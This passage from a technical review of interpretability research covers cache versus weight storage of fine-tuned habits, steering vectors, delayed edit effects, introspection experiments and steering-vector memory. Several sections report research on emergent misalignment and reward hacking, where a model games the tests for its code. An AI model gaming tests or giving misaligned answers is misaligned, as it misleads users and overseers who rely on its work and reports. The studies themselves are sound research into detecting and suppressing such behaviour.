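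In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a second paper from the same group, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine which shared positions matter. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. Some habits appeared only under the system prompt used in training, and others spread to all prompts. They then replaced the fine-tuned model's residual vectors at one layer with the base model's during prefill, either at the system prompt and user header or at the assistant header, the template tokens just before the answer.

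In models that mentioned goblins mainly under their training prompt, replacing the vectors at the system prompt removed much of the habit, while replacing those at the assistant header did little. The pattern was reversed in a model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", whose habit spread widely. The same relationship held for reward hacking, in which a model games the tests for its code, and the effects were largest in the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed these habits by editing the residual stream at a single layer, but they made the edits at past positions, which changed the keys and values later used to generate the answer.

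### Higher learning rates and full fine-tuning

Loos and Eberle's main results come from LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They varied this recipe mainly for German on Qwen2.5, at the "prompt minus one" level. At every learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \cdot 10^{-4}$, the LoRA fine-tune's cache was enough to make the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time. The fine-tune's reliance on its own cache changed much more with the learning rate. When given the base model's cache, fine-tunes trained at rates up to $10^{-5}$ stopped answering in German, but German persisted in 64% of answers at $10^{-4}$ and 86% at $2 \cdot 10^{-4}$. Refusal of harmless requests persisted in every answer at $10^{-4}$.

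Full fine-tuning reached the same point at a learning rate about eight times lower. When a full fine-tune read the base model's cache, it still answered in German 60% to 62% of the time at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and 97% of the time at $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$. When the base model read the cache of the fine-tune trained at the higher rate, it answered in German only 21% of the time. A full-rank update restricted to the matrices that LoRA changes gave nearly the same results as full fine-tuning, so the difference comes from the rank of the update, not the choice of matrices. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also finds that LoRA adds strong new directions to weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not.

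The German habit thus passes through three of the four categories as training gets more aggressive. At first the cache carries it, then either the cache or the weights are enough, and finally the weights carry most of it. The categories describe a particular training run at least as much as a type of behavior. Misalignment depended on both the cache and the weights after full fine-tuning at $10^{-5}$. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 5% to 8% of the time. That rate fell to at most 2% when they used the base model's cache entries for the prompt, and the base model gave misaligned answers at most 1% of the time when it used theirs.

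The training method can also determine whether there is much misalignment to exchange. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and got 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA but 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Loos and Eberle's largest model has 8 billion parameters, so their categories may not apply to larger models, even for the same task.

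### Models that keep a recurrent state

Qwen3.5-4B has no separate keys and values for each token in 24 of its 32 attention layers. These layers instead hold a matrix of fixed size that summarizes everything so far. As *PACE* (2026) points out, this state takes the place of the cache and does not grow with the text, and the layer reads and rewrites it at every token. The update rule comes from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*. With $M_t$ for the matrix after token $t$, and $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ for that token's key, value and query,

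$$M_t = \alpha_t\, M_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = M_t q_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1. The first sets how much of the old state is kept, and the second sets how far the new value replaces the value stored for the same key. Suppose the state returns 3 for a key of length one, and a new token arrives with that key, a value of 1, $\alpha_t = 1$ and $\beta_t = 0.5$. The state then returns $0.5 \cdot 3 + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 2$, whereas an ordinary cache would have kept both entries.

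In an ordinary attention layer, an edit to the current token's residual vector doesn't change the cache entries for earlier tokens. In a recurrent layer, the same edit can change the token's key, its value and the decay $\alpha_t$, so it can overwrite or fade what the layer stored about earlier tokens. In Qwen3.5, only the eight ordinary attention layers keep their old entries fixed.

For the recurrent layers, Loos and Eberle handed over the whole state at a chosen position, along with a short record of the last few inputs. The three classes behaved much as they did in the other two models, but the shift occurred in a different place. When the base model took over from the fine-tune at the end of the user's request, it scored only 0.02 to 0.17 for conventions and dispositions. Almost all of the shift came from the few template tokens after that point. Qwen3.5 ran without a system prompt,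 so the habit may be stored in the shared tokens that remain, or the base model may overwrite what the fine-tune had stored when it processes those tokens. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the exchange leaves open about steering

A habit that moves with the cache may still respond to a steering vector. Loos and Eberle replaced cache entries at every layer for many tokens, but did not compare this with an edit to the current token. They suggest LoRA may act like a learned steering vector written into the prompt and activate something the base model can already do. If so, adding a similar vector while the model writes might have much the same effect.

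*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a current-token edit can work. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice, with a penalty meant to prevent emergent misalignment. After two passes over the data, about 32% of answers on a general test were misaligned anyway. They then left the prompt unedited and, at each step of the answer, ran the base model on the same text and copied its layer-20 residual vector for the newest token into the fine-tuned model. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The fine-tuned model's own cache entries for the prompt remained in place, and layers 21 to 32 could still read them.

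In a separate test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced vectors only at prompt positions. This also reduced misalignment, most strongly at layers below 20, so the behavior depended partly on how the fine-tuned model processed the prompt. Even so, an edit to later tokens suppressed it completely. But the vectors they copied were different for every token, and the base model computed them from the whole text with its own cache, so the lookup took place outside the steered model, as in the example of the document and two questions. The result shows that a current-token edit can suppress such a habit, but not that a fixed vector can.

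Fixed directions have had partial success. Drake and Eberstadt removed one direction from the residual stream of a misaligned model, which cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. They also added such a direction to another model that shared only its pretraining, and 2.8% of that model's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. If such an edit also runs during prefill, it changes the prompt's cache entries, so its success does not show what editing only the current token would do. A fixed direction can also fail because it is the wrong one. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), removing a model's own misalignment direction lowered its misalignment, but removing a direction taken from training on insecure code raised it.

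Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, report a stronger contrast between cache and residual stream. They used two system prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, one for a terse nurse and one for an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. When they replaced the nurse's cache entries in layers 9 to 20 with those from a run as the graduate, the model used the graduate's phrases at a rate of 15.5 per 100 words. The replacement entries also covered words the model had already written as the graduate, so part of the effect may come from that text. The test covered one pair of characters, with ten answers of at most 50 tokens.

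When Sun and colleagues instead added a vector at layer 24 or 28 at every step, the next token's vector at that layer moved back by 98% to 100% of the amount added. They interpret this as the model restoring its state, and as a reason to edit the cache instead. But an edit at one layer cannot reach a later token's vector at the same layer unless it changes the text, so a measurement there would show a nearly complete return even if the steering worked. Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoided this problem by measuring the answers. However, they replaced the vector at every generated token, so their result does not show whether the misalignment would have come back once they stopped.

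## A brief edit that changes a later token

The write-path model explains how an edit can affect later tokens after it has ended. Huang and Liu traced such an effect through Qwen3-4B, where a change to one neuron just before the answer made the model output 15 instead of 17.

### From 17 to 15

The test prompts Qwen3-4B for an integer from 1 to 30. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, and in this test it always picks the most likely token. Without an edit, it answers 17. Among the thirty allowed answers, 17 has a probability of 0.60 and 15 has 0.40.

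Huang and Liu edited a neuron in the layer 29 MLP at the last position before the answer. The neuron's value multiplies a fixed vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, so changing the value is like adding a small steering vector at one position. Raising the value from −9.86 to −8.04 lowered the probability of 17 to 0.49 and raised that of 15 to 0.51. When they raised it by only 87.5% as much, the model still answered 17.

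Both runs start by emitting 1, the first digit of both answers. Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that digit. The two runs then have the same text and weights, and by the layer rule they differ only in the edited position's keys and values in layers 30 to 35. But the unedited run continues with 7 and the edited run with 5.

The margin between the two digits, measured after the model has processed the 1, is

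$$m = \log P(7) - \log P(5)$$

The margin was +0.390 without the edit, which makes 7 about one and a half times as likely as 5. The edit lowered it by 0.420, to −0.030.

In the write-path model, the immediate and lasting effects of an edit depended on the same number. A residual vector has many components, so an edit can change a later token without changing the current one.

### Exchanging the altered entries

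Huang and Liu saved the cache from each run and swapped the entries at the edited position before the model processed the 1. Swapping the keys and values of all six layers gave each run exactly the other's next-token probabilities. This was guaranteed, since those entries were the only difference between the runs, so it mainly confirms that the procedure works. When they swapped two layers at a time, layers 32 and 33 had the largest effect.

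| Cache entries at the edited position | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| All from the unedited run | +0.390 | 17 |
| Unedited, except layers 32 and 33 | +0.104 | 17 |
| Edited, except layers 32 and 33 | +0.257 | 17 |
| All from the edited run | −0.030 | 15 |

These two layers moved the margin by about 68% of the full difference in either direction. The answers changed less symmetrically because the edited run is much closer to a tie. Putting the unedited entries from any of the three pairs of layers into the edited run restored the answer 17, but putting the edited entries from any pair into the unedited run did not produce 15. Counting only changed answers would have suggested that the cache could undo the edit's effect but not transmit it.

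Huang and Liu also exchanged keys and values separately. In layers 32 and 33, values alone accounted for about 54% of the edit's effect and keys alone for about 14%. Most of the effect in these layers came from what the edited position contributed to the next token, and less from how much attention it received. The two effects aren't fully separate, because changing values in one layer also alters the queries in the layers above. Values produced 79% to 80% of the two layers' joint effect, which in at least one direction was just below the 80% threshold that Huang and Liu had set in advance for calling values dominant.

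### What the next token reads

The altered values affect the second digit through attention while the model processes the 1. To find which heads were involved, Huang and Liu created a hybrid run by replacing the edited run's values in layers 32 and 33 with those from the unedited run. They recorded the output of each layer 33 head in the hybrid run and copied selected outputs into the edited run.

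Copying the output of head 26 raised the margin by 0.153, or 36% of the edit's original effect, and returned the answer to 17. Copying the outputs of the other 31 heads together raised it by only 0.034, but this also restored 17 because the edited run was just 0.030 below a tie. Copying a control head's output had almost no effect, but that output had changed only about 4% as much as head 26's, so the comparison is weak evidence that head 26 is special.

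These replacements are current-token edits, made while the model processes the 1. Such an edit can therefore cancel the effect of altered cache entries, at least for one digit. The number ends with that digit, so the experiment doesn't test whether the effect would have returned.

The difference between head 26 and the other heads arose later in the model. The two replacements changed the residual stream by nearly the same amount and had nearly the same direct effect on the two digits' logits. Huang and Liu then repeated both replacements while holding the MLP outputs of layers 34 and 35 at their values from the edited run.

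| Outputs copied in layer 33 | Direct effect on the margin | Final effect | Final effect with later MLPs held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 26 | +0.022 | +0.153 | +0.033 |
| The other 31 heads | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.031 |

Holding the MLPs fixed reduced the gap between the two final effects from 0.119 to 0.0025. The later MLPs had responded much more strongly to head 26's output, although its direct effect was no larger. For the other 31 heads, holding only the layer 34 MLP fixed nearly doubled the final effect, to 0.062, while holding only the layer 35 MLP fixed cut it to 0.010. The size of an edit and its direct effect on the logits can therefore be poor guides to its final effect.

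### How far the example extends

Huang and Liu chose this prompt because the answer switched. They had measured 199 combinations of prompt and intervention across 18 prompts, and the most likely answer changed in only one. The unedited margin between 17 and 15 was 0.39 on this prompt, compared with a median of 19.8 across all 18 prompts. The same dose lowered 17 relative to 15 on every prompt, by an average of 0.284, but on the other prompts this was far too small to change the answer.

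The same thing happened with a new wording of the request. With a dose 5% larger, the margin between 7 and 5 fell from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed at 17. Replacing head 26's output still moved the margin in the expected direction, by 28% of the edit's effect. Huang and Liu then tried twelve more wordings, but only one met their conditions for the test, which included an unedited answer of 17. With that wording, the later MLPs again explained most of the gap between head 26 and the other heads, but the answer still didn't change.

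The traced path also carried only part of the effect. Layers 30, 31, 34 and 35 carried some of it, as did the keys and the other heads. The shares have different denominators, so multiplying them does not give the strength of a path.

The neuron accounts for little of the ordinary variation in the model's choice across contexts. Huang and Liu replaced its value with one recorded in a conversation with a different earlier number. This scored about 0.001 in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, where 1 means the answer probabilities fully match those of the other conversation. Replacing the cached keys and values of the earlier number at all layers scored 0.75 and 0.90 in tests of the second digit. The gap is partly a matter of scale, because the cache replacement changed far more activations, and the tests also scored different outputs. Still, a neuron that can steer the answer need not be where the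 model carries information about the conversation.

### The second digit of a sum

Juan and colleagues found a much larger delayed effect in arithmetic. They gave Gemma4-12B-it additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, as text or as images. They trained 22 directions at the output of layer 43, at the last position before the answer, so that copying a vector's components along them from another problem also copied that problem's answer.

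They then divided the directions into nine readout directions, which line up with the differences between the unembedding vectors of the ten digits, and thirteen hidden directions, which have no direct effect on which digit scores highest. Changing only the readout components gave the new first digit a probability of 94.7%, compared with 14.0% for changing only the hidden components.

This made it possible to edit the current digit and the next one separately. Suppose the problem is 17 + 14, and two other problems have the answers 52 and 57. With $h$ for the original vector, and $h_{52}$ and $h_{57}$ for the vectors from the other problems, the edit is

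$$h' = h + \Pi_D (h_{52} - h) + \Pi_L (h_{57} - h)$$

where $\Pi_D$ keeps only the part of a vector in the readout directions and $\Pi_L$ only the part in the hidden directions. Both sources call for 5 as the first digit, but they disagree on the second. When the model wrote the answer freely, it produced the number from the hidden directions in 69.2% of cases and the number from the readout directions in 3.7%.

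To test whether the cache carried this effect, Juan and colleagues ran 1,536 sets of three problems. They made the edit once, kept the resulting cache, and fed the same valid first digit in every condition. The table uses 52 and 57 as an example, but its probabilities are averages over all the sets.

| Readout components from | Hidden components from | Second digit 2 | Second digit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
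| 52 | 52 | 0.824 | 0.010 |
| 52 | 57 | 0.040 | 0.737 |
| 52 | no edit | 0.132 | 0.087 |

The digit from the hidden directions became the most likely one in 77.6% of cases. Hidden components from an unrelated number with the same first digit gave the 7 a probability of only 0.020, so the effect depended on which number the components came from. Because the first digit was fixed and the edit had ended, the edit could only have affected the later digit through the cache.

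They also followed the effect through the layers while the model processed the first digit. At each layer they compared the change that the swap caused in the readout directions with the difference between ordinary runs on the two answers. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way, was 0.113 after layer 44 and 0.722 after layer 45, and its median reached 0.852 in the final layer. Altered entries were already available to attention in layer 44, so the low similarity there shows only that whatever had arrived did not yet favor the right digit.

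The few layers above the edit were enough to store its effects. Calculated from the average probabilities, the swap moved the log odds between the two digits by about 7, compared with 0.42 in Huang and Liu's example. Much of the difference must come from the edits. Juan and colleagues trained their directions to control the answer and copied in components from a problem with the desired result, while Huang and Liu added a fixed amount to one neuron. Ministral-3-14B, a model from another family, showed the same delayed effect.

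Juan and colleagues interpret the hidden directions as a memory of the whole number, from which the model reads one digit at a time. As evidence, they show that these directions identify numbers left out when they aligned the different kinds of problem. In the redirection experiment, when the two sources differed in both digits, such as 52 and 67, the model combined the first digit of one with the second digit of the other, giving 57, in 51.6% of cases. A separately stored second digit would also produce this result, so the redirection alone does not show that the model stores the whole number. Juan and colleagues do not establish which attention heads read the stored information.

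### A word the model did not choose

The digit experiments changed the next part of an answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether an edit at earlier tokens can change a model's later account of its own reply. The work first appeared in 2025 and used nine versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Lindsey gives the model a sentence and asks what word comes to mind, then inserts a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own reply. Lindsey next asks whether the model meant to say that word or if it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 normally answers, correctly, that it was an accident.

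Lindsey then repeats the exchange with a steering vector for "bread" added to the residual stream at the tokens of the sentence, before the inserted reply. The vector is the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread", minus the average for other words. The visible text is the same, but the model now often says it meant the word. In the bread example, it also makes up a reason for thinking of bread, then backs away from it. Lindsey does not count that answer as calling the word an accident, so the measured effect includes some hesitant acceptances.

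Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the rate of calling the word an accident fell markedly when Lindsey added the matching vector in a range of layers around the middle of Opus 4.1. Three checks narrow down the explanation:

- A vector for a different random word tested whether any disturbance would do. The full effect required the vector to match the inserted word.
- Adding the matching vector after the inserted word, at the tokens of the question, did not have a similar effect.
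- Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the vector had simply overwritten it.

The second check is the most relevant to steering, because the same vector changed the answer when it was applied before the reply but not when it was applied after. This shows that making the model represent bread while it reads the question is not enough to change the answer. A different later edit, such as a vector for "yes, I meant it", might well work.

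The most effective layer was slightly past the middle. In another experiment, Lindsey added vectors to a sentence in the same way and asked the model to name the word it was thinking about. The best layer for that task was about two thirds of the way up, and adding vectors there did not make the model accept the inserted word. The cache must have carried the concept in both experiments, so accepting a word and naming one probably depend on different stored information.

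Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effects, though many of the other models showed some. Lindsey suggests that the model checks the inserted word against an earlier prediction of its reply, stored at the tokens before that word. However, editing the sentence also changes the inserted word's own cache entries. The model might judge how surprising "bread" is when it processes the word, and only retrieve that judgment when it is questioned later. Lindsey's experiment changes both sets of entries together, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

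### Changing the request after the reply

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) separated the two in a related test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The test used eight pairs of equal-length prompts. One prompt in each pair leaves the topic open, such as "Think of a food", and the other names it, such as "Describe haggis". The model answers and then reports whether someone else wrote the beginning of its answer.

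The researchers overwrote the cached keys and values of one request with those of the other. In the most informative version, they did this only after the answer, just before the model began to assess it, so the answer's own cache entries, including any record of surprise, stayed the same.

When the model had chosen its own topic, giving it the cache of the haggis request could make it report that its opening had been inserted. This worked in all eight pairs for at least one timing of the change. In the opposite test, G. and Lindsey inserted an opening such as "Haggis is" after the open request. In the five pairs where the model reliably noticed, it gave the correct verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Giving it the cache of the matching request reduced that probability to below 0.01 in four pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth.

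The model's verdict thus depends on the request's stored entries at the time of the verdict. But these entries contain the request itself as well as any plan the model formed while reading it. If the cached request is about haggis, an answer that begins with haggis looks natural, whether or not the model ever intended to write it. Lindsey's inserted-word test handles this problem better because it keeps the sentence and the request the same.

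G. and Lindsey also reproduced the effect of the cache edit by adding the resulting change in attention output at each layer, as in the earlier example of the document and two questions. This let them add only part of the change. Adding the part along directions that track surprise and uncertainty left the verdict unchanged, while adding the rest had the full effect of the cache edit. At least for this verdict, the comparison does not seem to use a stored representation of surprise.

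### Dependence on internal state and introspection

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A model's report about an internal state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, and the influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it, though Lindsey does not claim to have shown this last condition directly.

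The inserted-word experiment is good evidence that the model's report depends causally on its internal state, since the text never changes. But the report isn't fully accurate. With the matching vector, the model reports that it meant the inserted word. This may fit the altered internal state, but it is wrong about what happened, because Lindsey put the word there.

Lindsey suggests that an attention head might produce the same behavior by comparing the word in the reply with a stored prediction, which would require no general ability to examine internal states. The steering vector may also just make bread seem relevant to the sentence. Adding a sentence about a bakery to the input would presumably make "bread" an acceptable reply too, and comparing its effect with the vector's would help show whether the model treats an internal edit differently from a change in its input.

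Most of the follow-up work concerns another of Lindsey's experiments, in which a model has to notice and name a concept while the vector is still active. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, using two concepts and a reduced-precision version of the model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced detection in large open models, but the models could notice an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept. *Introspection or Entropy* tested 14 open models and found that active steering also pushed answers to unrelated factual questions toward "yes", on average about as much as it pushed answers about injected thoughts.

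To avoid steering the model while it answered, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, steered the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed a fixed first exchange. They then removed the vector, so the steering could affect the answer only through the cache, and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. With a plain question, steering barely changed the probability of "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, steering raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

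Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Answers to clear factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but answers to questions that the model often gets wrong moved by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts they moved more than the answers about injection. The stored entries also carried some information about which concept had been injected. In the best condition, the model's internal predictions at layer 62 identified "programming" from a list of nine concepts 99.9% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread". Prompts had inconsistent effects across models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

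Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that a model can report an earlier intervention, but they do not claim that it monitors its own thinking. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that models can detect injections but question whether they do so by representing their own state or only by responding to something irregular. In their tests, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe them, models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to the input. Neither result casts doubt on whether the intervention's effect persists. The steering had ended before the question began, so any effect on the answer must have come through the cache.

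## A pet's name and a dislike of jazz stored as steering vectors

In the experiments so far, the cache already held the information behind a behavior, and the experimenters tried to change or move it. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested whether a change to the residual stream could replace missing cache entries. A user says something in one conversation, such as "My dog's name is Pepper" or "I can't stand jazz music", and then begins a new conversation that doesn't contain the statement. Jumle recorded how the statement had changed the residual stream and added that change in the new conversation.

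In earlier work, *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) stored AI agents' skills as steering vectors built from successful and failed attempts at past tasks. For each new task, their system retrieves similar old tasks and computes a vector from them. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four agent benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3, compared with 37.9 for written step-by-step workflows. They left facts about the user to text retrieval because they assumed that facts do not belong in activations, an assumption Jumle tested.

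### Storing and recalling a statement

Jumle wrote three follow-up messages for each statement, such as "I want to discover some new music." The model processes each follow-up twice, once after the statement and once with a reference in its place, which may be another text or nothing at all. The shift for follow-up $j$ at a given layer is a weighted average of the differences over the follow-up's tokens:

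$$\Delta_j = \sum_t w_t\,(h_t^{\text{with}} - h_t^{\text{ref}})$$

The weights $w_t$ sum to one and are larger where the model is less certain of the next token.

Each shift gets a key, $k_j$, which represents the topic of the follow-up. To compute it, Jumle takes the follow-up's residual vectors from a run without the statement, rescales them to suppress what all texts have in common, averages them and normalizes the result to length one. Without the rescaling, the keys of unrelated topics were nearly as similar as those of related ones. A matrix $M$ then stores the shifts under their keys:

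$$M \leftarrow M + (\Delta_j - M k_j)\,k_j^{\top}$$

Right after this update, $M k_j$ equals $\Delta_j$. This is the rule that Qwen3.5's recurrent layers use, but without the decay and with full replacement.

In the new conversation, the system computes a key $q_t$ in the same way from the user's text so far. If $q_t$ is similar enough to a stored key, a gate $g_t$ switches from 0 to 1, and the system adds the recalled shift with strength $\alpha$:

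$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, g_t\, M q_t$$

With a single stored follow-up, $M q_t$ is $(k_1 \cdot q_t)\,\Delta_1$, so a topic with a similarity of 0.8 recalls 80% of the shift.

Jumle did this at the outputs of three late blocks in each model (20, 21 and 23 in the 24-block Qwen3.5-2B; 27, 28 and 31 in the 32-block Qwen3.5-9B). It adds the shift wherever the gate is open, which can include part of the user's question as well as the reply. The shift therefore changes some of what later tokens attend to, but only in the few blocks above the lowest edit.

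### The fixed-average argument

When the statement is in the prompt, attention recomputes its effect for every later token. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, express this effect as the difference between a layer's attention output with and without a piece of text. In linear attention, which omits the softmax, the difference for a query $q$ is

$$\delta(q) = \sum_{y} (k_y \cdot q)\, v_y = \Big(\sum_{y} v_y k_y^{\top}\Big)\, q$$

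where $y$ runs over the tokens of that text. The text acts as a matrix, and each query multiplies it to get a different vector. Averaging $\delta(q)$ over several queries gives only the matrix times the average query.

Suppose a statement of the dog's name adds one key-value pair to the cache, with value $v$. Four questions match its key with strengths 1, 0, 0 and 0, because only the first asks for the name. The average effect is $0.25v$, a quarter of the correct effect for the first question. Multiplying the average by four corrects this but also adds $v$ on the other three questions, where the effect should be zero. If the statement is instead that the user is vegetarian, and all four questions are about food, the strengths might be 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1. The average effect is then $v$, which is close to correct for every question.

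Jumle therefore argues that a stored shift keeps only what a statement contributes to every question, so it should preserve broad preferences but not facts. This limit applies to a constant vector, as in the earlier example of a document and two questions. Jumle's memory is slightly more flexible because $M q_t$ can mix the three stored shifts differently for different topics. But $q_t$ depends only on the user's text, so the added vector stays the same throughout a reply.

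Kwon, Choi and Sohn compared constant and query-dependent vectors in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026). They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts with 30 labeled examples of a classification task, then removed the examples and tried to reproduce their effect by adding a vector to the last token's final-layer output. They fitted each kind of vector on 256 unlabeled queries.

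| What the experimenters added | Average accuracy on eight tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5 |
| The average change | 55.7 |
| A linear function of the current vector | 75.2 |
| A small neural network's output, given the current vector | 77.7 |
| The examples themselves, in the prompt | 82.7 |

The constant vector did worse than using no vector, while the two vectors that depended on the query recovered about 61% and 74% of the gain from the examples. All three edit the current token.

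The final layer is a poor place for a constant, because no later layer can combine it with the query. In the same benchmark, an older method reached 70.8% by replacing the last token's vector at a layer chosen for each task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that such vectors give near-random accuracy on tasks that map in both directions, such as converting letters between upper and lower case. The model produced the right letter but confused the cases, although it often handled these tasks when the examples were in the prompt.

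### Forty-one statements

Jumle's 41 items are 15 leanings (such as being vegetarian, an early riser or on a tight budget), 8 dislikes, 6 choices of one thing among many (such as a home country), and 12 facts. Jumle compared replies with no memory, replies with the statement in the prompt, and replies with the memory at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The four controls, each at strength 2, were a random vector of the same size, another item's shift, a memory made from a neutral sentence, and the item's own memory with the gate removed. Qwen3.5-9B judged the replies. Jumle registered six claims and the rules for testing them before any run.

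The memory rarely interfered with other topics. At strength 2, about 98% of replies to 50 unrelated prompts matched the replies without the memory token for token. Without the gate, the share fell to 6% in the 2B model and 10% in the 9B model. The failures below therefore occur in conversations where the memory is supposed to be active.

### A name without a use for it

For each fact, two prompts required the information in the reply without asking for it, such as a request for a birthday message to the user's sister. Jumle counted a reply as clean use if it was coherent and used the right value as a fact about the user. With the fact in context, 96% of the 2B model's replies and 98% of the 9B model's met this standard. With the steering-vector memory, the best rates were 15% and 12%, both at strength 1.

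Stronger steering made the model produce the name more often, but not usefully. At strength 2, 89% and 86% of replies mentioned the fact without using it cleanly, mostly in repetitive loops. When asked for the dog's name, the model might write "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". At lower strengths, it usually said it didn't know.

The content of the stored shift helps explain this. Jumle passed the shift at each layer through the unembedding matrix to see which words it favored. The fact's word ranked in the top ten of about 248,000 tokens only in roughly the last sixth of the 2B model's layers and the last eighth of the 9B model's. Halfway through the layers, its median rank was about 70,000. This method is unreliable in lower layers, but the replies also suggest that the shifts in the late layers mainly raise the probability of one word.

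The memory also failed to help with questions such as "Is my dog called Pepper?" and "Is my dog called Max?" Without a memory, the models answered no to everything, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced set. They reached 94% with the fact in context, but never exceeded 50% with the memory. In the 9B model at strength 2, the memory moved answers toward yes by about the same amount whether yes was right or wrong.

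The loops suggest a cause other than averaging across questions. A vector for "Pepper" is appropriate just after "Your dog's name is" and almost nowhere else, yet the system adds it at every token of the reply. Adding it only at that position might well produce a correct sentence, but something else would then have to detect the position. Jumle also recorded the shifts while the model read the user's follow-ups, rather than at the point where it would write the name. Residual stream edits don't require either choice, so the experiment does not separate the effect of averaging from the effect of poor timing.

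### Broad preferences and the choice of judge

Jumle scored each reply about preferences +1 if it was coherent and suited the user, −1 if it was coherent but went against the user's preference, and 0 otherwise. At strength 1, the leanings raised the average by 0.20 in the 2B model and 0.11 in the 9B model, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 for the statement in context. At strength 2, the judge called 61% and 41% of replies incoherent, up from 14% and 3% without a memory, and the gains were no longer clearly above zero. The preregistered claim failed on both models because it required a gain at both strengths and a clear separation from every control.

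Jumle had four more models relabel all 34,200 replies because a Qwen model had judged other Qwen models. Under a majority vote of gpt-oss-20B, Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 0.36 and 0.28 at strength 2, and the claim passed on both models. However, it failed under each of these three judges separately. Jumle kept Llama in the majority vote but excluded it from the individual conclusions because 48% of the replies it labeled as using a fact did not contain the word, compared with 1% for the other added judges. The better result for leanings is therefore tentative.

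The effect also varied a lot between items, from strong for vegetarians, vegans, early risers and people who prefer quiet to absent for people with celiac disease, lactose intolerance or young children. The fixed-average argument doesn't explain this difference, since celiac disease should matter for food questions about as consistently as vegetarianism does. The six one-of-many preferences barely transferred at any strength. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, likewise found that steering toward writing preferences worked much better for some traits than for others. They also found that expression of each trait fell as they combined more vectors. Jumle tested each memory alone, but this could be a problem for a memory that has to store many statements.

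Another of the six claims, that the memory would not change accuracy on yes/no questions about facts, partly failed because accuracy in the 2B model fell by 15 percentage points at strength 2. This drop breaks the registered rule, but it is not evidence that the model can reason from the stored fact. The other four claims, on selectivity, the failure of facts, the late appearance of the word and the role of the reference, held on both models. Jumle did not do a planned human check of the judge, so all the preference scores depend on language models' labels.

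### A dislike that returns as a like

For dislikes, the result depended on which reference Jumle subtracted when writing the memory. The table shows the change in score at strength 1, relative to no memory. A positive number means replies moved away from what the user dislikes.

| Reference for "I can't stand jazz music" | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite, "I'm a huge jazz fan" | +0.23 | +0.25 |
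| The average of eight similar statements about rock, classical music and so on | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Nothing | −0.25 | −0.31 |

When the reference was the average of similar statements, the replies moved toward the disliked thing for every item. After the statement about disliking jazz, the 9B model recommended music by Miles Davis, Bill Evans or Chet Baker.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that mentioning jazz raises the score of jazz words by 5, that expressing dislike of any kind of music lowers it by 2, and that expressing enthusiasm for any kind raises it by 2. With nothing subtracted, a stated dislike of jazz then contributes $5 - 2 = 3$. Stated enthusiasm for jazz contributes $5 + 2 = 7$, and subtracting it leaves $3 - 7 = -4$, which moves replies away from jazz. A stated dislike of rock contributes only $-2$, since it doesn't mention jazz. Subtracting it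 leaves $3 - (-2) = 5$, because the dislike cancels and only the topic remains.

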